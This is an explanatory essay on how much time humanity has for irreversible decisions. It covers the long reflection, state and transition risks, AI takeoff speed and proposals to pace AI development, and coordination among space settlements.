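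Natural disasters may be a bigger reason to hurry than the receding galaxies. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Over a thousand years, that allows a risk of up to 1 in 870, about 6,000 times the share of galaxies lost in that time. The true risk could be much lower, since the estimate is an upper limit.

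Bostrom's comparison also depends on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. He is right that the total loss can remain huge with some discounting. But if value counts 1% less for each year it is delayed, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% makes up for only about two years of delay, not 20 million.

Speed also matters more on *person-affecting* views, which hold that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom notes that advanced technology might let people alive today live extremely long lives, and anyone who dies before it arrives loses that chance. If 1% of them die each year, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% is again worth about two years of delay.

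### The case for a long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity should use some of the available time for a *long reflection*. This would be a period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what sort of future to aim for before they do anything irreversible. The argument has five premises:

1. Humanity will face choices that it can't undo, such as sending settlers to galaxies from which they can never return.
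2. People don't yet know which long-term future would be best. Many past societies accepted slavery, and people today may be making moral mistakes that are just as serious.
3. More time for research and debate would improve the choice.
4. Waiting costs little compared with that improvement.
5. Humanity can wait safely, without anyone acting first.

Ord's figures strongly support the fourth premise, at least for anyone who doesn't discount the future. If the only deadline is natural, a thousand years of reflection is worthwhile when it improves the outcome by more than one part in 5.5 million. The fifth premise is much weaker.

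#### Waiting carries its own risk

Suppose that acting today would achieve half of the value that the best possible choice would, and that reflection gradually closes the gap. After *t* years, the quality of the choice is

$$q(t) = 1 - 0.5e^{-t/500}$$

Suppose also that the civilisation faces the same risk of extinction each year until it acts. Acting ends this risk because the civilisation then spreads to many places. The expected value is the quality of the choice multiplied by the chance of surviving long enough to make it.

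| Yearly loss or risk while waiting | Best length of reflection | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5.5 billion (receding galaxies only) | 7,800 years | over 0.999 |
| 1 in 870,000 (upper limit for natural extinction) | 3,400 years | 0.996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,200 years | 0.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 years | 0.54 |
| 1 in 500 or higher | 0 years | 0.50 |

If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, even the best length of reflection adds little. MacAskill and Ord avoid this problem by proposing that the risk be made very low before the long reflection starts. But getting to that point may require hard choices, which people would have to make without the benefit of the reflection.

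The table also applies only if acting ends the danger. A risk that would continue after the action, such as war between settlements, isn't a reason to hurry.

#### Rivals may not wait

A long reflection can end as soon as one group stops waiting. Suppose 100 groups could each launch settlers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so without the others' consent. The chance that they all wait another year is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, so the reflection would last about 10 years on average. For it to average a thousand years, each group's yearly chance would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

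An authority strong enough to hold everyone back could solve this problem, but it could also impose its own values permanently. MacAskill describes a related "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making their own values permanent. This is less worrying if there are only a few permanent rules, such as a ban on launching without consent, and they leave people free to disagree about everything else.

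#### Deliberation may not converge

People who start with different values may still disagree after a thousand years of honest argument. They may also come to agree for bad reasons, for example because one side is better at persuasion or controls the schools, so agreement alone wouldn't show they had found the right answer.

But reflection can be useful without full agreement. It can help people correct factual errors and find compromises. If people still hold ten incompatible views after reflecting, they could allot 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies to each view. Most of them might prefer this to a one-in-ten chance of controlling everything. The compromise fails for people who consider certain practices intolerable anywhere, such as creating beings that suffer.

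The third premise therefore requires a process in which better arguments tend to win, but it doesn't require everyone to reach the same conclusion. Nobody has ever sustained such a process for centuries, so there is little evidence of whether, or how quickly, it would improve the choice. The 500-year figure in the calculation is only an illustration.

### Risks of staying and risks of moving

Whether a longer window makes a civilisation safer depends on the kind of risk it faces. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. In a standoff between nuclear powers, for example, each year brings another chance of war.

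A *transition risk* comes from making a change and ends once the change is complete. In Bostrom's example, running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. A map of the mines would reduce the danger, but making one takes time.

#### When it is safer to hurry

Trammell and Aschenbrenner worked out how the speed of technological progress affects state risk. If the yearly risk $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, *A*, the chance of never having a catastrophe is

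$$S_\infty = \exp\left(-\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA\right)$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress. A society that passes through a dangerous stage twice as fast takes on half as much of this cumulative risk. For example, a stage with a risk of 0.2% per year has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if it lasts 100 years, and 9.5% if it lasts 50.

Stopping in the middle of such a stage is the worst option. At a risk of 0.2% per year, the chance of survival halves about every 350 years, so a long reflection would probably end in disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that even a return to the technology of 1924 would not be safe in the long run, because people would have to live through the dangers of the past century again.

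The advantage of speed can disappear if safety measures develop on their own schedule, however fast technology grows. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, danger grows with technology, while protective measures divide it by $(1+t)^2$ after *t* years. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

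Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect acceleration to reduce risk more often than not, partly because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. This depends on governments acting on that willingness. They also say that speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines, while holding back dangerous ones may do more good than changing the speed of everything.

#### When it is safer to wait

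Speed has no clear effect on transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

Suppose an immediate transition has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that *W* years of preparation reduce this to $0.1e^{-W/20}$. Meanwhile, the world faces a state risk of *h* per year, which ends with the transition. While the risks are small, another year of preparation reduces the total as long as

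$$0.005e^{-W/20} > h$$

If *h* is 0.1%, the transition should come after about 32 years, which lowers the total risk from 10% to about 5%. If *h* is 0.5% or more, the transition should come immediately. A longer window therefore helps only while each year of preparation removes more transition risk than the state risk that year adds, and waiting without preparing increases the total risk.

### When the change is fast

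The transition to AI far more capable than people could leave very little time to prepare. *Superintelligence* classifies AI *takeoffs*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The window for human decisions may be shorter than the takeoff, since people first have to notice that it has begun.

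Suppose governments need five years to negotiate a treaty and set up an agency to enforce it, but only two weeks to carry out a plan they have already agreed on.

| Window for human decisions | New treaty and agency | Plan agreed in advance | Automatic safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | In time | In time | In time |
| 1 year | Too late | In time | In time |
| 1 day | Too late | Too late | In time |

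Prepared plans that people have to carry out therefore matter most in the middle case, where Sandberg also sees a role for "cached" actions. With 30 years, governments can start from nothing, and with one day, only safeguards that are already running can help. Sandberg adds that people may be too slow to control a fast process, or too slow to decide what its goals should be. An automatic safeguard can help with control, but it can't choose the goals for them.

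Some recent evidence points towards the shorter windows. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the pace of development there had very roughly doubled, mostly because AI was helping with the work. If a law takes two years to pass, AI development at double the pace would advance as much in that time as it used to in four years. METR measured progress on well-specified tests. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

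Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. But Mother Jones found that even most people who worry about such risks expect the worst dangers to be a few years away.

Political institutions are slow compared with AI progress. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, notes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

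One response is to prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for this in a July 2026 open letter, quoted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support such preparation as long as the measures would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

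#### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and its protection against theft. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

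The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reported this estimate on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thought it slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

A rule that affects every new model could do more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.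 These estimates also rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent evidence that its assumptions are right.

Six weeks of preparation can still be useful even if the danger arrives only three days later. Anthropic can use that time to improve security and alignment before this particular model exists, which could reduce the transition risk from it. The improvements do less to reduce the risk from a competitor's model, unless the competitor adopts them too.

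Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects a sufficient slowdown to need an international agreement.

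### Deciding before settlers disperse

For a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, even a window of thousands of years would be too short for a joint decision. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a message takes about 100,000 years to cross it, and a reply takes just as long. A settlement with a thousand years to act can consult only neighbours within 500 light years, an area covering about one ten-thousandth of the galaxy's disc.

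Warnings can still be useful if the threat has to cross the galaxy. If a danger spreads from one edge at half the speed of light, a warning sent at the start reaches the opposite edge 100,000 years before it. If the danger spreads at 99% of the speed of light, the warning arrives only about 1,000 years ahead. Each settlement would have to prepare its own defence, because the whole galaxy would not have time to agree on one.

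Some galaxies are too far apart for people in them ever to exchange messages. Ord calculates that a traveller moving at the speed of light could go at most halfway to the edge of the reachable region and still return. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so settlers in seven eighths of the reachable galaxies could never get a report home after they arrive. Nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, but the expansion of the universe will cut them off from one another in about 150 billion years.

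These delays underlie the claim that, before its settlers disperse, a civilisation must make any choice that needs everyone's agreement. While they live close together, people can negotiate, check that others keep their promises and stop those who don't. Afterwards, just counting the votes could take 100,000 years, and a single refusal may be enough to defeat a proposal, which nobody may be able to do anything about.

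People can sometimes still change their decisions after the first launch, because a radio signal travels faster than any ship. If a ship left 10 years ago at 90% of the speed of light, a signal sent today catches up with it in 90 years. At 99% of the speed of light, it takes 990 years. But the settlers have to be willing to obey the new instructions, and if they aren't, the decisions have to be made by launch.

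#### Carrying the agreement along

One reply to this claim is that settlers can take shared rules with them and apply them without communicating each time. This works well for rules that depend only on what everyone knew at departure. For example, if all the settlers carry a map that assigns each galaxy to one group, they know which galaxies to leave alone even if they never hear from one another again.

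It works less well if the right action depends on later events elsewhere. Suppose all surviving settlements should have equal shares. A settlement can't know how much it may take until it learns which others have survived, and that news may be 100,000 years old when it arrives. Fixed quotas would avoid the wait, but the share of any settlement that died out would go unused.

Shared values are more flexible than rules, because settlers can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. But values can change, and Ord notes that a civilisation's aims could drift so far that it might be more accurate to say a new civilisation had replaced it. Suppose each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance per year of abandoning the founders' values. About 10% of settlements would have abandoned them after 100,000 years, and nearly all after 10 million years.

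Machines that store and enforce the founders' exact values could prevent this drift, but they would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The more reliably settlers keep to the original values, the more it matters that the founders thought carefully before the launch. A process for revising values would allow corrections, but settlements that revised them separately might end up with different values.

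Different values do less harm if the settlements can't threaten one another. Ord expects isolation to stop disasters from spreading between groups of galaxies, which could allow each group more freedom in how it lives. Until the groups are isolated, a war or a dangerous ideology in one place could still reach others. The founders therefore have most reason to agree in advance on who may settle where, how to prevent attacks, and what to forbid everywhere. They can leave many other questions to the settlers.

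Postponing dispersal until everyone agrees is also risky, because one disaster could kill everybody while they all live on the same planet. A civilisation could reduce this risk by spreading out a little while it deliberates. If the deliberation lasts a thousand years and requires 100 messages to cross the whole civilisation, one after another, the settlements can be up to 10 light years apart, which is far enough to include a few nearby stars. An asteroid could then destroy only one settlement, but a war could still spread to all of them.
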